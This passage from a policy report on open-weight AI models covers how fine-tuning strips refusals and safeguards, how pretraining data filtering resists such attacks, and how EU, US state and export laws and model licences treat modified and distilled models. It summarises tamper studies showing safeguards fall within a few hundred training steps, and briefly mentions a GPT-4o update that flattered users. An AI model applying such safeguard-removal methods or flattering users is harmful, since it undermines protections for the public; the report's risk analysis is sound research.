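Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, knew of no other leading open model whose developer had reported such tests before release. Thinking Machines, led by former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, has provided a second example with Inkling, released in July 2026.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes internal tests, outside tests by four organisations, and a fine-tuning study. In the fine-tuning study, the company trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests. The resulting models gave no new help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber tasks and were comparable to existing open models. This test was narrower than OpenAI's because the company removed refusals without trying to build dangerous skills.

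Inkling is partly a distilled model. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the final phase of Inkling's training used data generated by other open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A model made this way is unlikely to be far more dangerous than the models that generated its training data, though DeepSeek's and Alibaba's results show that distilled models sometimes gain a lot from further training.

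Outside testers have also examined closed models with their safeguards removed. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several versions of OpenAI's November model, including one without any biological safeguards. When SecureBio tested an early version with only the separate biology filters switched off, the model rarely refused one set of dangerous requests. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them. This kind of fix helps a closed model but would do little for published weights, because anyone could train the refusals away.

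### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning can raise a model's score on a dangerous-capability test by stopping it from refusing, bringing out ability it already had, or teaching it something new. These causes are easy to confuse. On the long biology questions, the released gpt-oss scored about 0% because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the experts. Much of that rise required no new knowledge of biology.

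Removing safeguards takes little compute. OpenAI reduced gpt-oss's refusals to nearly zero while keeping its performance on general science questions. According to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, outside attackers have needed at most several hundred training steps (updates of the weights) to defeat even the safeguards designed to resist tampering. Training a 7-billion-parameter model for 300 steps of 33,000 tokens each takes about 4×10^17 FLOP, which is 1/25,000 of the monitoring threshold in the MIRI draft treaty.

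*A Few Steps Further* (2026) likewise finds that defences against malicious fine-tuning weaken as training continues. The think tank CFG reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards have appeared since its release. CTC, a terrorism research centre at West Point, thinks the safeguards of every open-weight model can probably be removed.

Bringing out existing ability can also have a large effect. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology version's improvement to ending refusals and to web browsing, which lets a model look up facts it never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier study by Jain and colleagues that helps explain why a little training can have such an effect. The study found that fine-tuning usually put a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities, and that a little further training could revive the ones it had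 hidden.

The evidence on whether fine-tuning can add new ability is mixed. OpenAI built extra training data for finding errors in laboratory protocols, the skill in which its models were furthest behind experts, but gpt-oss still fell short. The cybersecurity training produced no clear gain. But DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter student improved greatly after training that used a tiny fraction of its pre-training compute. Some of that gain may also have come from dormant ability, but it changed what the model could do in practice.

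Compute is therefore a poor guide to what fine-tuning will achieve. A few hundred steps can remove safeguards, while a large run can add little if the model has already had similar training. At about $2 per chip-hour, the price implied by DeepSeek's figures, a million dollars would buy 500,000 H100-hours. That is nearly a quarter of the chip-hours used to train gpt-oss-120b, enough to exceed Pistillo and Villalobos's 15% threshold. OpenAI put off estimating the cost of its own attack, so it is unclear how much of that budget the attack would have needed. A limit on post-training compute would stop the most expensive attempts to add ability, but removing safeguards takes far too little compute to reach it.

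### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If fine-tuning can easily recover what a model has learned, a developer could try to keep the model from learning it at all. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed documents containing at least two terms from a list, which made up about 8% of the pre-training documents. A more selective version, applied late in training, passed the flagged documents to a small model that picked out the ones to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute needed for training.

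The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two tests of threat-related knowledge, and about as well as the unfiltered model on other subjects. When the researchers fine-tuned them on scientific text about the missing topics, the models withstood up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after pre-training. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not weaken the filter's effect, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics.

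This is a large improvement on earlier defences, but an attack still takes little compute. The longest attack took 17 hours on two H200 chips. By the rule of thumb, it used about 1.3×10^19 FLOP, or 1/1,800 of the original training compute. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more at little extra cost.

They expect good training data to be harder to get. The dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make, even though the material was fairly harmless, and truly dangerous data would probably require rarer expertise. Distillation could make such data easier to get. If the consortium also sold access to a stronger model with the missing knowledge, an outsider who got past its safeguards could use that model to write the training data.

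Filtering also failed when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, because the filtered models could use it well. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. Filtering does not seem to prevent behaviour that requires little specific knowledge, such as producing abusive text. The experiments were limited to small models and multiple-choice questions, so they are weak evidence about a leading model that can search and plan.

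OpenAI's experience with filtering was less encouraging. It filtered gpt-oss's training data for dangerous material and roughly halved several biology datasets. On biology tests, gpt-oss still did about as well as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the details of the filter matter. Halving a dataset probably leaves plenty to learn from, which may explain why it had much less effect than removing nearly everything on a topic.

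Work in 2026 extended the tests to specialised scientific models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) examined models of 35 million to 3 billion parameters that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at handling viral proteins without harming their performance on other proteins. But *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that the protection does not necessarily last when someone fine-tunes the model.

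Even the narrow scientific systems that MAGIC would share first would therefore need testing for what someone could do with them in biology. Thinking Machines also raises the possibility that a capable enough language model could work out the missing facts by reasoning. If so, better filters might protect weak models more than strong ones.

### Gains that leave the weights unchanged

An outsider can also make a model more useful without training it. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that AI policy focuses too much on models and too little on what people add to them. They discuss three main sources of improvement: more computation for each answer, better systems built around the model, and restricted resources such as classified data. The second category includes fine-tuning for a narrow purpose, but the other examples do not change the weights.

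Users can set how long the gpt-oss models reason before answering, and the extra computation can raise scores substantially. Moving gpt-oss-120b from the low setting to the high one raises its score on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition from 50.4% to 92.5%, and on graduate-level science questions from 67.1% to 80.1%. The gain on the mathematics test is as large as many developers get from further training.

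More computation helps with some tasks more than others. OpenAI's worst-case study used the high setting, and biology scores did not improve when OpenAI also had the model answer each question several times and took the most common answer. For the professional hacking puzzles, OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve three-quarters of them at least once. An attacker searching public code for flaws could tolerate that many failures, but one trying to break into a live system unnoticed probably could not.

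Software around a model can matter as much. Google's Big Sleep gave a language model tools for reading and testing code, and found a previously unknown security flaw. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex system around Anthropic's Claude Code for an espionage campaign. Goemans and colleagues point out that once someone has worked out how to build such a system, the method can spread freely. They also worry about restricted resources, because a developer cannot easily test how its model would perform with a government's secret data on weapons or software flaws.

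A treaty rule about training would not cover these improvements. The MIRI draft's limits, for example, would not apply, because none of the improvements changes a parameter. The licence for modifications in *A Narrow Path* might cover added software if regulators read "modifications" broadly, but then a customer who connected a model to a search engine might also need a licence. It seems more sensible to treat such improvements as use of the model and consider them when deciding whether to release it.

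Policing fine-tuning after the weights are released would be hard. Gpt-oss-120b runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and gpt-oss-20b needs only 16 gigabytes, so inspectors looking for large clusters would find nothing. Goemans and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could watch for unusual computing patterns, but admit that privacy law and commercial pressure might prevent it. Cloud monitoring also cannot detect someone using their own computer.

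One reasonable objection is that the underlying model still determines most of what a system can do. Goemans and colleagues accept that many of the most impressive systems use models at or near the frontier, and they want to supplement existing controls on models, not replace them. For a consortium, the objection is a reason to be careful about which weights it publishes, because the choice of weights is the part of the system it controls.

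### Testing before an irreversible release

A consortium could reduce the risk by testing the altered versions that outsiders are likely to make. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends considering a range of possible variants, including ones made by distillation or by merging models. AISI recommends giving auditors full access, since they cannot assess changes to a model by looking only at its answers. On the evidence from gpt-oss, Inkling and the filtering experiments, the consortium should at least test versions that:

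- no longer refuse dangerous requests
- have had further training on the best available data, including answers from the consortium's strongest models
- can use search, specialist software and documents on dangerous subjects
- have plenty of time and many attempts at each task
- combine these changes.

The last item matters because O'Brien and colleagues' defences failed against a combination of attacks, though some of the defences could withstand those attacks separately. The consortium should also publish its limits before running the tests. Otherwise its members would struggle, as METR did, to judge whether a result was good enough.

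A consortium would be unusually well placed to run such tests because its methods would be more advanced than those outside, so it could try attacks that outsiders might not manage for years. It could also open a model gradually, as Thinking Machines proposes. Under that approach, it would first sell the model's answers, then let customers fine-tune the model on the consortium's machines, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming happened. During the first two stages, it could watch what customers did and withdraw their access.

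Even thorough tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do. Wallace and colleagues list several ways in which they may have underestimated gpt-oss, including small training sets, simple tools and dangerous documents that an attacker could add back. Someone may later improve on each of these, and the improvements would work on copies of the weights that people already have.

When a closed model proves worse than expected, its owner can replace it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluation found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot withdraw the copies of gpt-oss-120b that people have already downloaded, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues report that the model had more than 3 million downloads a month. If a new technique made a consortium's published model dangerous, governments could forbid the technique,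 but anyone with a copy of the weights could still apply the technique in private.

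## European and US laws on modified and distilled models

The EU, California and New York have already written rules on when an altered model counts as a new one and who is responsible for it, as did the US Commerce Department in a short-lived export regulation. These rules mostly require developers to document, test and report on their models. A developer who crosses a threshold takes on extra duties but can continue, and none of the rules reserves AI development for particular organizations.

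### The EU's one-third test

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Under the Act, fine-tuning can create a new model, but the Act does not specify when whoever did the fine-tuning becomes its provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when this happens. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

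The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most capable and poses "systemic risk", which brings heavier duties.

An outside developer who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change is significant. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original. In the fine-tuned example, a third is about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. The developer used 2×10^24 FLOP, or 20% of the original compute, so it does not become a provider.

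The European Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach the threshold. Its *General FAQ* presents this as a way to protect innovation, since most developers can adapt a model without taking on a provider's duties. Cursor's Composer 2 may be an exception. A Cursor employee's figure implies that the company added three times as much compute as Moonshot had used, which would be nine times the one-third threshold.

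When the developer does not know how much compute went into the original model and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original poses systemic risk and a third of 10^23 if it does not. The released model in the fine-tuned example took 10^25 FLOP, and the presumption of systemic risk begins only above that figure. If the consortium kept the figure secret and nobody had classified the model as a systemic risk, the threshold would fall from 3.3×10^24 to 3.3×10^22 FLOP, and the same fine-tuning run would exceed it sixtyfold. A consortium could spare outside developers this problem by publishing its compute figures.

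### What a new provider has to do

For an ordinary model, the new provider's duties cover only the modification. The provider must document the changes, adopt a copyright policy for the new training data and publish a summary of that data. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

The duties are much heavier if the original model poses systemic risk, because the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The new provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate and secure the model, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risk.

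That reasoning suggests that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, though Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) finds it unclear who bears the burden when someone else modifies a model. Foreseeing these effects could be demanding. In its tests of gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed an attacker with a million-dollar budget. Such an attacker could probably not reach a third of the original training compute, so OpenAI would have had to anticipate the result before publishing the weights.

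When outside developers fine-tune a model through an API, the owner keeps the weights. The European Commission considers control over the weights an important factor in deciding who modified a model. A consortium that let customers fine-tune its models on its own machines might therefore remain responsible for every version they made.

### How the EU counts a teacher

The Commission checks whether a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A developer who starts from existing weights must include the compute that trained them, but one who distils a model by training on its answers may leave out all the compute used to train that model. Aguirre's count includes it.

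The compute used to generate the teacher's text counts if the text is not publicly accessible, including compute used for answers the developer threw away. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Casper and colleagues left open what to count when a developer buys answers from someone else's model. The Commission's rule seems to include the compute used to generate those answers but not the compute used to train the model that produced them.

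On this count, the distilled example comes to about 7.24×10^23 FLOP. If the developer had rejected nine answers for every one it kept, generation would have taken ten times as much compute, but the total would still be about 7.6×10^23 FLOP. The model is therefore general-purpose, and its developer has the ordinary duties of a provider. The student's pre-training alone would lead to the same result.

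Public synthetic data does not count, because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data. Posting the teacher model's answers online first would therefore lower the count, but by less than 1% in the distilled example.

A developer who distilled the same teacher into an existing 8-billion-parameter model would not become a provider, because training on the teacher's text takes 1.9×10^20 FLOP, far below the threshold of a third of the student's pre-training compute, or 2.4×10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter student improved greatly with little extra compute, which shows that the test can miss a large change in ability.

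The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. This could cover an unusually good student model, but the Commission says the required level will rise as the best models improve. If a consortium had a monopoly, the best models would be its own, and a student two years behind them might never qualify, even if it could help someone build a weapon. To cover such a student, a treaty would need a fixed threshold for dangerous capabilities.

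The Commission accepts that training compute is an imperfect proxy and is looking for alternatives that small companies could easily use. The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) warns that distillation and fine-tuning may quickly make compute a poor proxy.

### European enforcement in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes later deadlines for high-risk systems, a ban on apps that undress people in images, and several smaller changes, but mentions none to the one-third test. (The law firm gives 2026 dates for the guidelines on general-purpose models. The European Commission dates them 18 July 2025.)

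The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The maximum fine is the higher of the two figures. The Commission can also ask a provider to recall a model from the market.

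The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the office prefers technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those fail. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

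### California's two bills

California's legislature passed a much stricter bill in 2024, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, but the governor vetoed it. The bill would have applied to "covered models", which took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. A fine-tuned version of a covered model would also have been a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

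A model with lighter changes would have been a "covered model derivative". As Foley (2024) described the bill that July, derivatives included copies fine-tuned with less than 3×10^25 operations and copies altered after training in other ways. Inside Global Tech also lists unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. A student model is not a copy of its teacher, so it fits none of these descriptions.

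Under the bill, someone who heavily fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new one, with all of a developer's duties. Someone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning had essentially no duties, according to *Guide to SB 1047* by the blogger thezvi. But the original developer could not release a covered model or a derivative if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable critical harm. Of the laws and bills considered here, this restriction came closest to a ban, although it depended on risk and did not reserve anything for one institution.

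The state's next attempt, SB 53, is much less demanding. According to Goodwin (2025), it requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report serious incidents. It took effect in January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and other modifications. The heaviest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

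### New York's distillation clause

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 explicitly covered some distilled models. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), its definition of "frontier model" included models made from another frontier model by knowledge distillation, if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million. The act defined knowledge distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

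That last phrase might have excluded many student models. For example, a developer could have argued that DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter student fell too far short of R1 to be similar, and the act's definition included no test of similarity.

The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the whole of the earlier article and replaces it with one that drops the distillation clause and the minimum cost from the definition of "frontier model". The new definition covers any foundation model (a broadly trained model that people can adapt to many tasks) that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

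Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms the clause's removal and describes the new definition as following California's. Since the clause was therefore dropped as part of a broader move to match California's law, its removal is weak evidence that legislators had considered distilled models and judged them harmless.

The new law counts the computing power used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". An outsider who adapted a frontier model would therefore have a frontier model too. But the law defines a "frontier developer" as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. On the most natural reading, a person who adds a little training to another company's model does not fit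 that definition and has no duties under the law. The original company must report on substantially modified versions that it releases itself, so no one is clearly responsible for the outsider's version.

### The export rule on published weights

In January 2025 BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, issued a rule on the weights of the most advanced closed models. According to Perkins Coie, the rule imposed a worldwide licence requirement on exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The government has since rescinded it.

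The rule did not control published weights, because US export law does not apply to published technology, but it did cover some closed models built on them. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a model derived from published weights was controlled only if the additional training exceeded 2.5×10^25 operations or 25% of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher.

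The rule therefore classified a derived model by what its developer had added, much as Casper and colleagues would do with free resources. According to Faegre Drinker, "operations" included fine-tuning but not collecting and curating training data. Presumably, they would not have included the teacher's own training either. In its April 2026 memorandum, the White House objected to how foreign companies collected American models' answers, but it did not replace this rule with a new one for the resulting models.

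### The examples under each law

Few outside developers do training runs large enough to test these laws, so the last column of the table multiplies the compute in the fine-tuned example by ten. In that column, training the released model took 10^26 FLOP, and the outside developer adds 2×10^25 FLOP. The laws apply only above their thresholds, so the table treats a model exactly at a threshold as slightly above it.

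| Law or bill | Distilled example | Fine-tuned example | Fine-tuned example, ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, under the 2025 guidelines | Ordinary provider's duties | No new provider | No new provider |
| SB 1047, vetoed | Not covered | Not covered | A derivative, for which the original developer answers |
| SB 53, in force | Not covered | Not covered | A frontier model, but probably no duties for the outsider |
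| RAISE Act, June 2025 version | Not covered, because the distillation costs too little | Not covered | No duties unless the outsider has spent over $100 million on frontier models |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Not covered | Not covered | A frontier model, but probably no duties for the outsider |
| Export rule, rescinded | No licence needed | No licence needed | No licence needed |

Only EU law would impose duties on the developer of the distilled model in the example, and none of the laws would count the teacher model's training. The outside developer would probably have no duties under any of them even for the larger fine-tuning run, although that run would be twenty times MAGIC's limit.

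### A share, a fixed number or a minimum cost

Under the EU's one-third test, outside developers can use more compute to modify a model if more compute was used to train it. They can use about 3.3×10^23 FLOP to modify a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, and about 3.3×10^25 FLOP to modify one trained with 10^26 FLOP. The second amount is 33 times MAGIC's limit for an entire training run.

The Commission set the threshold as a share of the original training compute to treat models of different sizes equally. Training a larger model on the same data takes proportionally more compute, so the test is in effect whether the developer trained on more than a third as many tokens as the original provider did. This is a fair way to decide who should write the documentation, but for a consortium it gives outside developers the most freedom with the most capable models, which the monopoly is supposed to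 guard. A smaller share, such as the 15% that Pistillo and Villalobos proposed, has the same weakness.

Several developers could also train a model one after another. Suppose three companies each add 30% to the training compute of the model they receive. The final model has had about 2.2 times the original compute, but no single company has passed the one-third threshold. The guidelines have no rule for combining their contributions.

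A fixed compute threshold avoids the scaling and some of the splitting, but it becomes outdated. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, by thezvi, quotes an earlier draft of the bill that set the threshold at 25% of the original model's compute. The later figure of 3×10^25 operations was 30% of the compute for the smallest covered model, but would be 6% for a model the size of Grok 4, at about 5×10^26. As models grow, proportionally smaller changes count as new models under a fixed threshold. Better training methods also let developers achieve more without reaching it.

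Lawmakers expected that these thresholds would need updating. SB 1047 would have let a state agency adjust the compute figure from 2027, the European Commission can change the AI Act's thresholds, and New York's new office will recommend updates to its law every year from 2028. Amending a treaty would take much longer, so a consortium's members would probably have to let a technical body change the thresholds.

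Minimum costs protect small developers but work poorly for distillation because distillation is cheap. In the distilled example, generating the teacher's text and training the student on it would cost roughly $6,000, at about $2 per chip-hour and the H100 speed that Wani and colleagues assume. Adding the student's pre-training brings the total to about $1 million, a fifth of New York's former minimum.

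For $5 million, the developer could generate and train on more than 3 trillion tokens of the teacher's text, which is within the range Lambert's assumption gives for Alibaba's 2026 campaign. The June 2025 act also imposed duties only on developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on frontier models. The distillation clause would mainly have affected large companies distilling their own models, and few of the outside developers a consortium would worry about.

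A minimum set in dollars also exempts more computing as prices fall. SB 1047's $10 million minimum for fine-tuning would have had no effect at these prices, because reaching the bill's compute threshold of 3×10^25 operations would cost over $40 million. If computing became five times cheaper, the minimum would begin to exempt some runs that met the threshold.

### From duties to a ban

The thresholds in these laws can be loose because a mistake usually affects only some documentation. The European Commission accepts estimates of training compute with a 30% margin of error. A developer who reported a modification of 3×10^24 FLOP might have used 3.9×10^24, enough to make them a provider in the fine-tuned example. Under a treaty that made the larger run illegal, the two sides would argue over that margin.

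A consortium would also have to cover developers that these laws leave out. The EU's duties apply when a provider puts a model on the market, so they may not cover a laboratory that keeps its model to itself. New York exempts universities doing academic research, and its definition of a "person" includes only nongovernmental organisations, so a state body could train a frontier model there without becoming a frontier developer. A treaty would have to cover governments, because they would be the outsiders most able to challenge a consortium.

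The penalties are too light to enforce an exclusive right. New York can seek up to $1 million from a large frontier developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Its law also bars large frontier developers from developing a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, so the rule works as registration and does not let the state block a model it considers too dangerous to build. Even the EU's power to recall a model would achieve little once people had downloaded the weights.

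To protect a monopoly, a treaty would need a way to stop a training run before it finished. Under the AI Act, a provider that expects a model to exceed 10^25 FLOP may already have to notify the Commission before training ends, and a treaty could require it to ask for permission instead. The developer of the distilled model in the example would still have nothing to report, because its total training compute is less than a tenth of the EU's threshold.

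## What the Llama, Gemma and Kimi licences allow

AI companies set rules on derived models in the licences for their published weights and in their terms of service for API customers. These rules depend on what a developer wants to build, how large its business is and whether it names the model it started from, and few of them mention compute. A consortium would have to write similar terms for anything it released or sold.

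### Llama

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 under a licence that banned using the model or its output to improve language models outside the Llama 2 family (Meta, 2023). Developers could fine-tune Llama 2 and publish the result, but they could not train a Qwen model on its answers. Meta kept the ban for Llama 3.

Meta dropped the ban a year after Llama 2. Its *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* (July 2024) lets developers train other models on Llama's outputs and in exchange requires the names of derived models to begin with "Llama", as Henderson and Lemley (2024) point out in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*. This is an easy way to make a model's origin public, but not everyone complies. DeepSeek built its 8-billion-parameter student on Llama 3.1 and called it DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which broke the rule unless Meta had agreed to an exception.

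Every version has also required a company to get a separate licence, which Meta can refuse, if its products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before that version's release. Fortune (2023) described this as a way to lock out rivals. A company that passes 700 million after the release can keep using the version it has. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) keeps the limit, and Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds rights to the multimodal models from people and companies based in the European Union.

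### Gemma

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* contain the broadest definition of a derived model. The terms, last modified on 1 April 2026, apply to Google's open models before Gemma 4. A "Model Derivative" can be a modified copy of Gemma, a work based on it, or any other model made to perform like Gemma by transferring patterns from its weights, internal operations or outputs. The definition expressly includes training on synthetic data that Gemma generated. Google has used this wording since at least April 2024, and its *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* apply it to medical models.

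Google's definition of a derivative depends partly on purpose. A company that trained a spam filter on email sorted by Gemma would probably not have made a derivative, because nobody intends the filter to perform like Gemma. Nor, probably, would a developer whose web data happened to contain text generated by Gemma. Aguirre's compute count handles both cases poorly. Google's wording avoids this problem, but a developer could dispute what the developer had intended.

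Google allows derivatives but attaches conditions to them. Anyone who distributes one must:

- write Google's use restrictions into their own agreement with users, as an enforceable term
- give recipients a copy of Google's terms
- mark any files they have modified.

If a developer breaks the terms, Google can end the agreement, and the developer must then delete every copy of the model and its derivatives, including models distilled from Gemma. None of the conditions limits how capable a derivative may be.

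Gemma 4 has a separate licence. It is probably Apache 2.0, since NVIDIA lists both Apache 2.0 and the older Gemma terms for a model from the Gemma family. Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source licence with no rule on training other models. If it covers Gemma 4, Google no longer tries to control models distilled from its newest open models.

### DeepSeek and Kimi

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT License, a standard licence with almost no conditions, and stated that developers may distil R1 to train other language models. The distilled models it had built on Llama were still subject to Meta's conditions, because the base model's licence also applies to them.

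Moonshot AI's licences were at first nearly as permissive. The licence for Kimi K2, released in July 2025, adds one condition to the MIT License. A product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display "Kimi K2" on its interface. A forum discussion, *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model*, quotes the same clause for K2.5, released in January 2026.

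The licence for Kimi K3 is stricter, as Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, noted when the weights came out on 27 July. Companies that sell access to language models now need a separate agreement with Moonshot AI for any commercial use of K3 or its derivatives if they and their affiliates together take in more than $20 million in any 12 months. Internal use is exempt, as is use through Moonshot's own products or its certified hosting partners.

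Interconnected, a technology newsletter, calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. By late August, Moonshot was negotiating revenue-sharing deals with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to a Reuters report excerpted in Slashdot's *China's Moonshot In Talks With Microsoft, Amazon, Google Over K3 Revenue Sharing* (2026). These companies preferred to negotiate even though Moonshot had already published the weights, so the threat of a dispute evidently has some influence on large, visible businesses, whatever a court would decide.

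The K3 licence covers "derivative works" without defining them. A fine-tuned copy of K3 clearly qualifies, but a student model trained only on K3's answers probably doesn't, because it contains none of K3's weights or code. If a consortium copied Moonshot's wording, its licence would therefore cover the fine-tuned example but probably not the distilled one.

### Closed services

Companies that sell access to their models without releasing the weights have stricter terms. Henderson and Lemley collected such terms from 2023 and 2024. OpenAI and Google barred customers from using outputs to develop competing models. Anthropic barred developing competing products and services, including training AI models. Microsoft had the broadest ban, which prohibited using Copilot's data to improve any other AI service, even indirectly. Resellers pass such bans on to their customers. Databricks, for example,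 includes Google's in its own customer terms.

The bans are still debated in 2026. Sequoia Capital's *To Distill, or Not to Distill?* complains that Thinking Machines could lawfully train Inkling on answers from Kimi K2.5 but not on answers from GPT or Claude.

| Model or service | Training other models on its outputs | Main conditions on derived models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 and 3 (2023–24) | Only models in the same family | Separate licence for companies with over 700 million users |
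| Llama 3.1 (2024) | Allowed | Name must begin with "Llama"; same limit on large companies |
| Gemma before version 4 (terms of April 2026) | Allowed, but the student may be a derivative | Pass on the use restrictions; delete if Google ends the agreement |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Expressly allowed | Keep the copyright notice |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | No restriction | Large products must display the name |
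| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | No restriction | Same, plus a separate agreement for most companies selling model access |
| OpenAI and Google services (2023–24 terms) | Not for competing models | The same ban applies |

A ban on competing models would suit a consortium poorly. A company uses such a ban to protect its sales, so it can ignore a customer who builds a dangerous model for a different market. A consortium would care much more about that customer than about a harmless model that took some of its business.

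### The Composer 2 dispute

In March 2026 the coding company Cursor launched Composer 2 as its own model without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5. VentureBeat reports that a developer called Fynn discovered this within hours. Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a proxy, a program that can display the requests passing through it, and saw a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor had blocked this kind of interception with its previous model and soon blocked it again.

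Cursor's Lee Robinson confirmed the connection that day, and co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged the company should have disclosed it from the start. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) also reported the admission.

It is less clear whether Cursor broke the licence. The newsletter Natural 20 put Cursor's revenue at a reported $2 billion a year. That is about $167 million a month, more than eight times the level at which a product must display "Kimi K2.5", so under the published terms Cursor should have shown the name. But in a statement on 20 March, which Willison reproduced, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it was using the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". If the partnership had its own terms, the display clause may not have applied. The clause quoted for K2.5 makes no exception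 for partners, though Moonshot added one to the K3 licence four months later. VentureBeat suggests only that Cursor may not have met the attribution requirement at first.

The dispute ended without a public penalty. Cursor promised to name the base model next time, and its technical report now names Composer 2's base model, according to Constantin (2026) in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*. In November Cursor's developer, Anysphere, told two committees of the US House of Representatives that it planned to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. It had made no decision and set no timetable.

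Composer 2 was an easy case because Cursor had left the original model's name in its software and admitted the facts at once, and the model's owner was content. If Cursor had renamed the model, outsiders would have needed technical tests to find out where it came from. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in its joint report with the House's China committee, warns that a company can adapt and rename a downloaded model and pass it on in other products without disclosing its origin.

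A model's owner may not know who uses it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or maintained an agreement with one, although Airbnb runs customised Qwen models and DoorDash reported using 25 families of Chinese models.

### Why owners struggle to enforce these terms

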